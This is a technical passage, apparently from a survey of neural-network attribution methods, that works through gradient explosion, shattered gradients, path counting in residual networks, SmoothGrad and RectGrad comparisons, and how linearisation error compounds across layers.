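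Philipp and colleagues derive a similar effect for relative sensitivity. If a block's convolutions alone would multiply relative sensitivity by r, adding a skip signal k times as large as their output reduces that factor to about 1 + (r − 1)/(k² + 1). With r = 1.21 and k = 3, the growth over 50 blocks falls from a factor of about 13,800 to about 3.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, asked which routes the gradient takes. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. With 54 blocks to go through or around, it has 2⁵⁴ paths. Most of them pass through about half of the blocks, and more than 95% pass through 19 to 35. (*Path-conditioned training* counts individual channels and positions as well, and finds 2.64 × 10¹³⁶ paths in ResNet-50 for images of 32 × 32 pixels.)

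Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient arrives by paths of each length. They picked k blocks at random, sent the backward signal only through the convolutions of those blocks and only through the skip connections of the others, and repeated this 1,000 times for each k. The size of the signal at the input fell roughly exponentially with k. After they multiplied this size by the number of paths of that length, almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up 0.45% of all paths.

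A single number p, the factor by which each block's convolutions multiply the signal, is enough to reproduce this result approximately. The number of paths through k blocks is the binomial coefficient C(54, k), so their total weight is C(54, k) × pᵏ, which peaks near k = 54p/(1 + p). With p = 0.26, the peak is at 11 blocks, and nearly all the weight lies between 5 and 17. Long paths are more numerous, but each additional block reduces a path's gradient to about a quarter of its previous size.

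This calculation adds the sizes of the signals as if they all pointed in the same direction. In the real gradient, signals from different paths partly cancel, so the total for each length is an upper limit on its contribution. Still, two other experiments support the importance of short paths. In one, a network was trained using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, so it mostly used paths of about 11 or 12 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training. In the other, removing a single block from the trained residual network hardly affected its accuracy, except at blocks that reduce the resolution, whereas removing any layer from a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance.

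The network's depth can be measured in three ways. It has 54 blocks. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) defines effective depth as the average length of all paths, weighted equally, which would be 27 blocks here. Weighting the paths by gradient gives an average of about 11. VGG-16 has only one path through its layers, so all three measures agree. If the gradient in ResNet-152 is distributed similarly, most of it crosses far fewer than 152 layers, so distortions have fewer steps in which to compound.

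A short gradient path does not imply a shallow computation. The gradient splits exactly into one term per path, but the logit does not, because the output of each block depends on the blocks before it. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, make this explicit for blocks of the form z + λF(z), where λ scales the convolutions' output. The output after n blocks is

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + …

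The second sum runs over pairs of blocks, with i before j, and each term contains the slope of the later block, Fⱼ′, multiplied by the output of the earlier one. The number of terms across all orders grows as 2ⁿ, so the output can explode unless normalisation or a small λ limits it.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, measured interactions between blocks in trained networks. They switched each block's convolutions on or off in all 256 combinations for ResNet-18 and all 65,536 for ResNet-34, always keeping the skip connections. They calculated how much each group of blocks adds to the logit beyond what its smaller subgroups add. The squared contributions were largest for groups of 5 out of 8 blocks in ResNet-18 and 10 out of 16 in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, groups of up to three blocks accounted for only 14% of the total.

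These percentages are not shares of the logit, since large terms with opposite signs can cancel. Networks with most blocks switched off are also unlike anything in training, which may inflate the interactions. But the experiment shows that the path lengths found by Veit and colleagues apply to small changes around one input and don't measure how many blocks the network needs to recognise it.

### When explosion harms a map

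If explosion multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor, it does no harm to a single map, because programs usually divide the scores by the largest absolute value before choosing colours. Scores of 0.002, 0.001 and −0.001 become 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and so do the same scores multiplied by 13,800.

Unequal growth is more serious. Suppose the backward signal at a late layer has two components of equal size, and over the next 50 layers one grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer while the other stays the same size. The first ends up 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as large as the second. In a map scaled to the first component, the second appears at less than 1% of full strength and is practically invisible.

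The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since the logit responds 117 times as strongly to the first component. The map is misleading only if it is read as showing how much the late layers relied on each component. If the layers are linear, multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this by accounting for each component's value in the image, which may be small even when its gain is high. Real layers mix directions, so the same component rarely has the highest gain in every layer, and 117 is an extreme case for these two gains.

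Half-precision numbers, which many programs use to save memory, have a maximum of 65,504. A signal that starts at 1 exceeds this after 117 layers at a gain of 1.1, or after 58 layers at the gain of 1.21 found in an untrained batch-normalised network. The program then records infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN ("not a number"). Single precision reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which a gain of 1.1 exceeds only after 931 layers. Starting the backward pass with a smaller number also avoids overflow, and it scales the whole attribution map equally.

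Rounding can still erase the smaller components of a gradient. Two components that start equal, with gains of 1.1 and 1.0 per layer, differ by a factor of about 2,048 after 80 layers. In half precision, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so if the two components are added at the same pixel, the smaller one is lost.

### Why gradient sizes in different layers are not comparable

Comparing or adding scores from different layers raises a problem even without explosion, because the scale of a hidden layer is arbitrary. The two-layer example showed this for a factor of 10. The general argument takes any ReLU layer, with biases, and the weighted sum that follows it:

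h = ReLU(Wx + b), z = Vh + c

Suppose we multiply W and b by a positive number k and divide V by k. Because k is positive, ReLU(kWx + kb) = k × ReLU(Wx + b), so the activations change from h to kh. The next layer then computes (V/k)(kh) + c = Vh + c, so z and the outputs of all later layers are unchanged.

Let g be the gradient of the logit at z. The gradient at h was gV and is now gV/k. Gradient times activation is unchanged, because (gV/k) × (kh) equals gV × h for each unit, but the gradient alone changes by a factor of 1/k.

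The table shows this for one unit with x = 3, h = ReLU(2x + 1), S = 4h and k = 10.

| Quantity | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight and bias | 2 and 1 | 20 and 10 |
| Activation h | 7 | 70 |
| Outgoing weight | 4 | 0.4 |
| Logit S | 28 | 28 |
| Gradient at h | 4 | 0.4 |
| Gradient times activation | 28 | 28 |
| Input gradient | 8 | 8 |
| Gradient with respect to the incoming weight | 12 | 1.2 |
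| Gradient with respect to the outgoing weight | 7 | 70 |

The input gradient stays the same because the image's units don't change. Gradients with respect to weights change, so they are no more comparable across layers than gradients with respect to activations.

Each unit can have its own k, so rescaling can change how the units in a layer rank by gradient size. Philipp and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that any trainable network has an equivalent network whose Jacobians grow exponentially at any chosen rate. This network makes the same predictions and trains equally well once the training updates are rescaled to match. A plot of raw gradient size against layer number can therefore show an explosion that has no effect on what the network computes.

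Gradient times activation is unaffected by rescaling, but adding it up across layers is still a mistake. In a ReLU network without biases or skip connections, each layer's scores sum to the logit, so adding the scores of ten layers counts the same output ten times.

### A test of ranking across layers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested whether gradient size identifies the important parts of small transformers. A transformer processes a sequence with attention heads, which move information between positions, and with small fully connected networks. Ye's models had four layers, each with four heads and one fully connected network, or 20 components in total. Ye trained them to reverse or sort lists of three to seven whole numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. The study used nine trained models for reversal and ten for sorting, each from a different random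 start.

Ye ranked the components by the size of the gradient of the training loss with respect to each component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Ye then ranked them again by how much accuracy fell after replacing each component's output with its average. The two rankings agreed fairly well on reversal, with a mean correlation of 0.72, but much less well on sorting, where the mean was 0.27 and one model had a correlation of −0.18. Replacing outputs with zero instead of the average gave similar results.

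Ye calls a component a Gradient Bloat if its gradient ranks it at least six places too high, and a Hidden Hero if its gradient ranks it at least six places too low. The table gives the results for attention heads, with counts summed over all ten sorting models. Layer 0 is nearest the input.

| Layer | Mean gradient size | Gradient Bloats | Hidden Heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 21 | 1 |
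| 2 | 0.093 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0 | 17 |

Gradients in layer 1 were 3.3 times as large as in layer 3, and the misranking followed the same pattern. Some of the misranking may be due to scale alone. A head multiplies its input by one matrix and the result by another, so multiplying the first matrix by k and dividing the second by k leaves the head's output unchanged but changes the gradient used for the ranking. Dividing each gradient by its layer's average before ranking would show how much of the misranking remains.

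Ye also removed components in groups. In the reversal models, removing the two clearest Heroes lowered accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, and removing the two clearest Bloats lowered it by 10.1. On sorting, removing the Heroes lowered accuracy less (13.9 points) than removing the Bloats (25.4 points). Removing Bloats together lowered accuracy by 43.8 points, compared with an average of 3.1 points each when they were removed one at a time.

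Ye concludes that the Bloats can replace one another, so each is dispensable only while the others remain. The paper describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this figure comes from dividing the whole group's loss by the average loss for one member. Judging by the table, each model has three or four Bloats, whose separate losses would add up to about 11 points, so the joint loss is about four times the prediction. This is still a large interaction. It weakens the claim that gradients overvalue these heads, because the heads matter a great deal as a group, which testing them one at a time does not show.

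The setting differs greatly from attribution in a deep convolutional network. The models were tiny, the tasks were artificial, and four layers are too few to show exponential growth. The gradients were of the loss with respect to the weights. They measure sensitivity to changes in the weights, as Ye acknowledges, not an activation's contribution to a logit. The results are evidence against ranking components in different layers by raw gradient size, but they don't show how well gradient times activation would have done.

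## Gradient shattering: why gradients at nearby inputs stop agreeing

Unlike explosion, shattering can occur while the gradient's size stays constant. In a toy network with one input x between 0 and 1, each layer folds its range of values in half. The first layer leaves x unchanged up to 0.5 and turns larger values into 1 − x, so its outputs lie between 0 and 0.5. The second layer folds this range at 0.25, the third at 0.125, and so on. Each fold needs only two ReLUs. For the first layer, ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) equals x below 0.5 and 1 − x above it. Every fold has a slope of +1 or −1, so the gradient of the whole network always has size 1. But with each layer, its sign changes more often across the input range, so gradients at different inputs can stop agreeing.

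| Layers | Gradient at x = 0.30 | Gradient at x = 0.32 | Distance between sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0.125 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.0625 |

After ten layers, the gradient changes sign about every 0.001 along the input, so the gradient at 0.30 is practically useless for predicting the gradient at 0.32. If a network's gradient were 1,000 at both inputs, the problem would instead be its size, since the two gradients would agree perfectly.

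### From a random walk to white noise

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found the same effect in networks with random weights. They wanted to know why skip connections still help so much when initialisation and batch normalisation already control the gradient's size. Their simplest networks had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They plotted the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

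With one hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the outgoing weights of the units that are on. As x increases, units switch on one at a time and each adds a random weight, so the derivative follows a random walk. Neighbouring points have similar derivatives because their sums share nearly all their terms. If 100 units are on at one point and 101 at the next, the sums differ by a single weight.

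With 24 layers, the curve looked like white noise, in which each value is independent of the one before. Residual networks were in between. At 50 layers, their gradients at neighbouring points were still correlated, while those of a 50-layer network without skip connections were indistinguishable from white noise.

### Counting shared paths

Balduzzi and colleagues explain the loss of correlation by counting paths. They consider a unit L layers below the output of a fully connected network with N units per layer. The network uses He initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2/N.

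1. The gradient at the unit is a sum over paths to the output. Each path contributes the product of its L weights if all its units are on, and nothing otherwise.
2. The weights are independent and average zero, so the contributions of two different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs are therefore correlated only through paths that are on for both.
3. If half the units in each layer are on, there are (N/2)ᴸ active paths. Each contributes a variance of (2/N)ᴸ, so the gradient has variance 1 at any depth.
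4. For two typical inputs, a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both. They share (N/4)ᴸ paths, which gives a covariance of (N/4)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ.

Since each gradient has variance 1, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs equals their covariance, which is 1/2ᴸ for L layers. With two layers of 200 units, each input has 10,000 active paths, of which 2,500 are shared. Each path contributes 1/10,000 to the variance, so the variance is 1 and the correlation is 0.25. After ten layers, the correlation is below 0.001.

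"Typical" here means that the two inputs switch units on and off independently, like coin tosses, which is unlikely for two nearly identical images. For closer pairs, the same counting gives a correlation of sᴸ, where s is the share of units on for one input that are also on for the other, assumed to be the same in every layer. After 50 layers, the correlation is 0.61 for s = 0.99 but only 0.005 for s = 0.9. Depth therefore shrinks the neighbourhood within which gradients agree, but very close inputs can still have similar gradients.

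The assumption about typical inputs also depends on batch normalisation. In fully connected networks with 100 units per layer, Balduzzi and colleagues found that two inputs both activated a quarter of the units on average only when the network used batch normalisation. Without it, the share rose with depth until the layers were practically linear, as in the plain networks that Philipp and colleagues tested. Such layers add little shattering. Batch normalisation makes most units active for some inputs and inactive for others, which uses the nonlinearity more fully but also shatters the gradient.

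In a plain network, the normalisation that makes the theorem's assumption realistic also makes gradients explode at initialisation, so explosion and shattering occur together. The theorem's case, in which gradients keep a constant size while their correlation vanishes, is therefore an idealisation.

### Skip connections slow the loss

A skip connection adds an unchanged copy of the signal, whatever the input. At each layer of a residual network without normalisation, this copy contributes 1 to the growth factors of both the variance and the covariance. The route through the ReLU contributes another 1 to the variance factor but only 1/2 to the covariance factor. The variance therefore grows by a factor of 2 per layer and the covariance by 3/2, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)ᴸ.

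Multiplying each layer's output by 1/√2 would prevent explosion by keeping the variance at 1, but the gradients would still shatter because their correlation would remain (3/4)ᴸ.

Batch normalisation has a much larger effect on residual networks, because it weakens the route through the ReLU at each successive layer. Some designs also multiply the output of this route by a small number β. In the analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues, layer ℓ multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + u and the covariance by 1 + u/2, where

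u = β² / (β²(ℓ − 1) + 1)

The variance grows to β²(L − 1) + 1 over L layers. When u is small, 1 + u/2 is close to √(1 + u), so the covariance is close to the square root of the variance. The correlation is then about 1/√(β²(L − 1) + 1), which falls as 1/(β√L) for large L.

The table gives the correlations that follow from multiplying the exact factors.

| Network | Variance after 100 layers | Correlation, 10 layers | Correlation, 50 layers | Correlation, 100 layers |
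|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Skip connections, no normalisation | 10³⁰ | 0.06 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections and normalisation, β = 1 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Skip connections and normalisation, β = 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Balduzzi and colleagues report that the last two correlations are 0.1 and 0.7 at 100 layers. The shorter formula, 1/(β√L), would give 1 instead of 0.7, so it is accurate only when β²L is large.

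A small β preserves the correlation but also reduces what each layer contributes to the computation. The paper makes this trade-off explicit for highway networks, which mix a layer's input and output in fixed proportions. If the output's share of the variance is 1/L, then as the network gets deeper, the correlation approaches 1/√e, or about 0.61, but each layer changes its input less.

### How far the result applies to real classifiers

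The theorems cover fully connected networks at initialisation. To test whether convolutional networks behave similarly, Balduzzi and colleagues built batch-normalised networks with 2 to 50 layers and computed input gradients for batches of CIFAR-10 images. They measured agreement by the effective rank of the gradient matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 if all gradients point the same way, and 256 if 256 gradients of equal length are at right angles to each other.

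Effective rank grew much faster with depth in networks without skip connections. The average gradient over a batch also shrank faster in these networks, because gradients pointing in unrelated directions cancel. These results support the theory for convolutional layers, but the networks were apparently untrained.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested whether shattering hinders training. They paired each ReLU with one that receives the negated input and gave the two opposite outgoing weights, so the network was linear at first. On CIFAR-10, networks initialised this way, with up to 198 layers and no skip connections, performed about as well as residual networks. Ordinary ReLU networks became less accurate with depth and, at 198 layers, fell below the 40% accuracy of a linear classifier. The new initialisation also used orthogonal weight matrices, which the comparison networks lacked, so preventing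 shattering may not explain all of the improvement.

Attribution research mainly lacks measurements of shattering in trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training but do not measure by how much. Later papers often cite their result to explain noisy maps without testing that explanation. A direct test would be to train networks of several depths and compare the gradient at each image with the gradients at slightly altered copies.

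Shattering also differs from noise within a single map. Balduzzi and colleagues write that gradients lose their spatial structure, by which they mean structure across inputs, not across the pixels of one image. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so it has no shattering, but its weights may still look like static when arranged as a picture. Shattering can explain why a map changes when the image barely changes, but it is not necessarily the cause when a map is speckled.

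### Irrelevant features as a rival explanation

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, list three earlier explanations:

- The scattered pixels really do matter to the network.
- The gradient jumps wherever a ReLU or max-pooling unit switches, so it varies from place to place for no meaningful reason.
- Important features have small gradients because the output is saturated, meaning that it hardly changes near the image.

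Shattering belongs with the second explanation. Kim and colleagues object that researchers had built methods on these explanations without verifying them, and propose another cause. A ReLU passes any feature with a positive value, whether or not it matters to the class. Irrelevant features therefore keep paths open for the gradient to flow back to the background.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a saliency map can highlight useless pixels by replacing the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. Training on these images left accuracy about the same, but the network's gradient in the patch was not zero. They conclude that saliency maps can be misleading.

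This conclusion is too strong if the maps are read as sensitivity. In the version of the test that compared methods, the patch was the same in every image, so training does not push the network to become insensitive to it. Suppose a logit includes 5 times a patch pixel whose value is always 0.4. This adds 2 to the logit for every image, which the bias can offset. The gradient of 5 is correct because changing the pixel would change the logit, even though the pixel never helps distinguish the classes.

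In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images, removed hidden activations from the object or the background in random order, and tracked the gap between the correct logit and the next highest. Removing object activations reduced the gap more. Yet the feature maps showed no clear difference in how often object and background features survived the ReLUs. The researchers judged this by eye and left the counting to future work.

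Kim and colleagues also displayed the gradient at successive layers of Inception v4, a deep network trained on ImageNet. Background gradients were small in late layers and grew toward the input. They call this growth noise accumulation and describe it as exponential. It resembles the unequal growth that explosion can cause, and it can occur with a single image, so it is distinct from disagreement between images.

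### Removing irrelevant paths with RectGrad

If irrelevant features cause the noise, blocking them during the backward pass should remove it. Kim and colleagues do this with Rectified Gradient (RectGrad). At each ReLU, RectGrad multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient arriving there, and passes the gradient on only if the product exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of the products in that layer. For most ImageNet maps in the paper it was the 98th, so about 2% of the units passed a gradient back. At the input, RectGrad multiplies the remaining gradient by the pixel values and usually sets negative scores to zero.

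The paper illustrates the choice of criterion with four units whose activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and whose gradients are 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The first unit has the largest activation, and the fourth has the largest gradient but is inactive. The products of activation and gradient are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so RectGrad keeps the second unit, which raises the output most. It discards the third, which has the largest effect, because that effect is negative. A RectGrad map therefore cannot show all the evidence against a class.

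With a threshold of zero, RectGrad matches guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal wherever a unit is off or its gradient is negative. It shares some of that method's insensitivity to late layers.

Kim and colleagues compared attribution methods by altering CIFAR-10 images, training new networks on them and measuring accuracy. In the first test they replaced the highest-scoring pixels, which should reduce accuracy if the scores are good. In the second they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels, which should have little effect. The table summarises accuracy in the first test and loss of accuracy in the second, so lower is better in both.

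| Ranking of pixels | Highest-scoring pixels replaced | Lowest-scoring pixels replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The gradient did no better than a random ranking. RectGrad's lead over gradient times input is small in the first test, so most of its improvement there may come from multiplying by the pixel values. Its lead in the second test is much larger and supports the claim that RectGrad identifies pixels the network can do without. However, this doesn't establish that irrelevant features cause all the noise, since a rule that blocks 98% of units would also block noise from other sources.

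### SmoothGrad as local averaging

SmoothGrad takes a different approach and leaves the backward rule alone. It adds random noise to the image several times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

average map = (1/n) × Σ M(x + εᵢ)

Here M is the original map and each εᵢ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the noise usually has a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, or about 26 to 51 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that averaging cancels the random parts and keeps the main signal, but makes the attribution slightly less local. If the random parts are independent, averaging 50 maps reduces them to 1/√50, or 14%, of their original size.

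SmoothGrad's average gradient is also the gradient of a smoothed function, the average logit over noisy copies of the image. Suppose the output is 3x plus the folding network from the start of this section. The output's gradient alternates between 4 and 2, and it averages 3 over many folds, which is the slope of the underlying trend. The folding network alone has gradients of +1 and −1, which average to about zero. SmoothGrad can therefore recover a trend hidden by shattering only if the function has one at the scale of the noise.

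The method's success shows that gradients around an image contain components that change within this distance and partly cancel when averaged. These components may not have been produced by depth, since averaging would help with any function that curves sharply. A cleaner map is also not necessarily more faithful to the original network, because the average includes the network's behaviour on visibly noisy images.

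Averaging also cannot remove a sensitivity that is the same in every copy, such as the gradient of 5 at the constant patch pixel. Consistent with this, SmoothGrad still assigned a substantial share of the attribution to the random patch in Kim and colleagues' test, while RectGrad and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with reference values, assigned it little.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that adding noise during training also sharpens maps, and that combining this with averaging maps over noisy copies of the input gives the clearest results. The noisiness of a map therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as on its architecture.

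### Recent tests of smoothing

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared attribution methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The test set had 565 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, each with the object's outline marked. SmoothGrad averaged 50 samples with a noise level of 20%. LRP-γ, a variant of LRP that gives more weight to positive connections, needed no averaging.

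| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | LRP-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images whose highest-scoring pixel is on the object | 36.1% | 70.6% | 87.3% |
| Attribution localisation (higher is better) | 0.411 | 0.517 | 0.644 |
| Maximum sensitivity to small changes in the image (lower is better) | 1.290 | 0.597 | 0.300 |
| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.08 |

SmoothGrad almost doubled the share of images whose highest score fell on the object, and its maps were more stable. It also ranked pixels better than the gradient in a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels and tracked the output. Its result on CIFAR-10 was near random, but the networks and tests there were different.

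The stability figures are among the closest available evidence that gradients in a trained network disagree at nearby inputs, but they come from a single depth, so they cannot show that depth caused the disagreement. ViT-B/16 also uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs, so sudden switching cannot be the only reason averaging helps.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) lists shattering as one of several causes of irregular gradients but does not measure it. Its method, ERIG, moves in steps from a black image to the real one and divides the change in output at each step among the pixels. A pixel with gradient g receives a weight proportional to exp(g²/τ). A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, which prevents isolated large gradients from dominating the attribution map.

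Myana and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on six ImageNet networks. In all six, SmoothGrad's maps were less noisy and overlapped the marked objects better, but they were less useful for finding the pixels the network relies on. When they revealed pixels in order of their scores, the network's confidence rose more slowly with SmoothGrad than with any of the five other methods, again in all six. On ResNet-101, SmoothGrad scored 0.183 on this test, compared with 0.395 for Integrated Gradients and 0.489 for ERIG.

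ERIG's lead in stability and noise is harder to interpret because some of the measures depend on the scale of the scores. The noise measure is the negative logarithm of the estimated variance, so dividing every score by 1,000 improves it by 6 points without changing the pattern of the map. ERIG led by 6.7 to 10.5 points, but its weights are positive and sum to 1, so every pixel gets a tiny score when the weights are nearly equal. On ResNet-101, ERIG beat the next best method more than 100-fold on the absolute change of the map, but only about 12-fold on a measure that corrects for scale. Some of the remaining advantage may also come from nearly equal weights, since a map that gives every pixel the same score is very stable but uninformative.

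### Do larger networks give worse maps?

If shattering strongly affected trained networks, gradient maps might worsen as networks get deeper. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested this indirectly in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They trained or fine-tuned 11 models on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs, repeated each run with three random seeds and applied five attribution methods. To evaluate each map, they took the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the marked region, and calculated the fraction that fell inside that region.

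The table shows this fraction for plain gradient maps from the ResNets trained from scratch. The last column gives the share of the image that the region covers, which is roughly what a random ranking would score.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.18 |
| Pets | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.30 |
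| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

Depth made little difference. Cedro and Chlebus found no consistent benefit from larger models across all the architectures and methods, but these ResNet results show no clear deterioration with depth either. The maps for the pet images were only slightly better than a random ranking at every depth, even though the networks classified the images almost perfectly.

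This is weak evidence against shattering. All four networks have skip connections and batch normalisation, and the theory predicts that correlation falls slowly in such networks. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and ResNet-101 has 33, so if each block counts as one layer with β = 1, the predicted correlation at initialisation falls only from 0.39 to 0.20. Overlap with a marked region is also a poor substitute for comparing gradients at nearby images, since a network may rely on the background. Trained networks without skip connections would be a stronger test, because the theory predicts that their correlation falls exponentially.

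## Compounding error: using a gradient to measure a whole contribution

Backpropagation computes a derivative exactly, apart from rounding. Each step multiplies the signal by a layer's true Jacobian, so the input gradient of a 152-layer network is as correct as that of a two-layer one. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of ways to compute derivatives, describes the results as accurate to machine precision. *Challenges in automatic differentiation and numerical integration in physics-informed neural networks modelling* (2024) warns that the exact formulas are evaluated in finite-precision arithmetic, so rounding can cause trouble in unfavourable cases. Rounding error is normally tiny, however. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested a formula that rebuilds a network's output from its gradients and biases, and found discrepancies of about 10⁻¹⁵ or less.

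Larger errors arise in two other ways. A user may multiply the gradient by the input and treat the result as the input's contribution, although the slope at one point may not describe the whole change in the output. An attribution method may also replace a layer's exact backward step with its own rule, as DeepLIFT and LRP do. In both cases, small errors at many layers can add up to a large one at the pixels.

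### How errors at successive layers combine

Measuring a whole contribution means comparing the image x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. Let hₖ and hₖ′ be the activations of layer k for the two. For each layer there is a matrix Mₖ that converts the change in the layer's input into the change in its output exactly:

hₖ − hₖ′ = Mₖ (hₖ₋₁ − hₖ₋₁′)

For a convolution, Mₖ contains the weights, since the bias cancels in the subtraction. For a ReLU, it contains each unit's change in output divided by its change in input. If a unit's input rises from −1 to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, so the ratio is 3/4. The gradient instead uses the slope at the image, which is 1.

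Multiplying the matrices of all n layers gives S(x) − S(x′) = Mₙ · … · M₁ (x − x′). A backward pass with these matrices would therefore produce scores that account for the whole change in the logit. Call its signal at layer k rₖ, so that rₖ₋₁ = rₖMₖ. A real method computes a different signal, qₖ, and makes a new error eₖ at each layer:

qₖ₋₁ = qₖMₖ + eₖ

Let dₖ = qₖ − rₖ be the error accumulated so far. Subtracting the exact step from the computed one gives dₖ₋₁ = dₖMₖ + eₖ. The error is zero at the output, so applying this rule n times gives the error at the pixels:

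d₀ = e₁ + e₂M₁ + e₃M₂M₁ + … + eₙMₙ₋₁ · … · M₁

Each layer's error passes through all the earlier layers, which can enlarge or shrink it. The table shows a network with three layers of one unit each. Starting from the output, the layers' exact factors are 2, 0.5 and 3.

| Backward step | Exact signal | New error | Computed signal | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
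| Layer 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1 | 3 | −0.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The formula gives the same result: −0.3 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3. The error of 0.2 at layer 3 and the error of 0.1 at layer 2 each add 0.3 at the input, and the error of −0.3 at layer 1 cancels one of them.

How fast the error grows depends on whether the layers' errors are in the same direction. If every layer makes the signal 2% too large, after 50 layers it is 1.02⁵⁰ = 2.69 times its correct size, an error of 169%. This can happen even when every derivative is exact. For example, if a layer raises a positive number to the power 1.02, its slope times its input is 2% more than its output. With 50 such layers, gradient times input is 2.69 times the output it should explain.

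If the errors instead point in independent directions and the earlier layers don't amplify them, their squares add, so the total is √50 × 2%, or about 14%. If each earlier layer multiplies the errors by 1.1 while the exact signal stays the same size, the same independent errors add up to about five times the signal. If the signal also grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, the relative error returns to 14%. Explosion therefore makes compounding worse only when the errors grow faster than the signal.

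A similar result exists for the forward direction. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) removes parameters from each layer and bounds the resulting output error by a weighted sum of the layers' errors. Each layer's error is multiplied by the product of the norms of the later layers' parameters, which can be very large. The paper argues that this growth is manageable because the output grows by the same product. But how much a layer amplifies its input depends on the input's direction, so the error and the output need not grow equally.

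### Biases as the source of error in ReLU networks

Depth alone does not produce an error in the total, since gradient times input sums to the logit in any ReLU network without biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, extend this to networks with biases:

S(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂S/∂bⱼ

The second sum covers every bias in the network, including the shifts from batch normalisation, which Srinivas and Fleuret found were often much larger than the ordinary biases. In the earlier two-layer example, a bias of −2 left the scores summing to 11 instead of 7. The unit's gradient is 2, so the bias term is −2 × 2 = −4, which accounts for the difference.

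Applying the formula to both the image and an all-zero baseline gives the linearisation error of the total. Write gⱼ(x) for the gradient at bias j. Then

S(x) − S(0) − Σ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ = Σ bⱼ (gⱼ(x) − gⱼ(0))

A bias therefore contributes to the error only if the gradient at its unit differs between the image and the baseline. Each additional layer with biases can add more of these contributions, positive or negative.

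*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) applies the same idea at any layer. The logit equals the sum of gradient times activation at that layer plus the bias terms of all later layers. For a photograph of a gazelle, ResNet-50 produced a logit of 18.3, but at many layers gradient times activation summed to a negative number. Grabska-Barwińska then gradually reduced the network's biases to zero and retrained it to match the original outputs, which recovered more than 99% of its performance. In the new network, gradient times activation summed to the logit of 20.2 at every layer, so a 50-layer classifier can have no error in the total.

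### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

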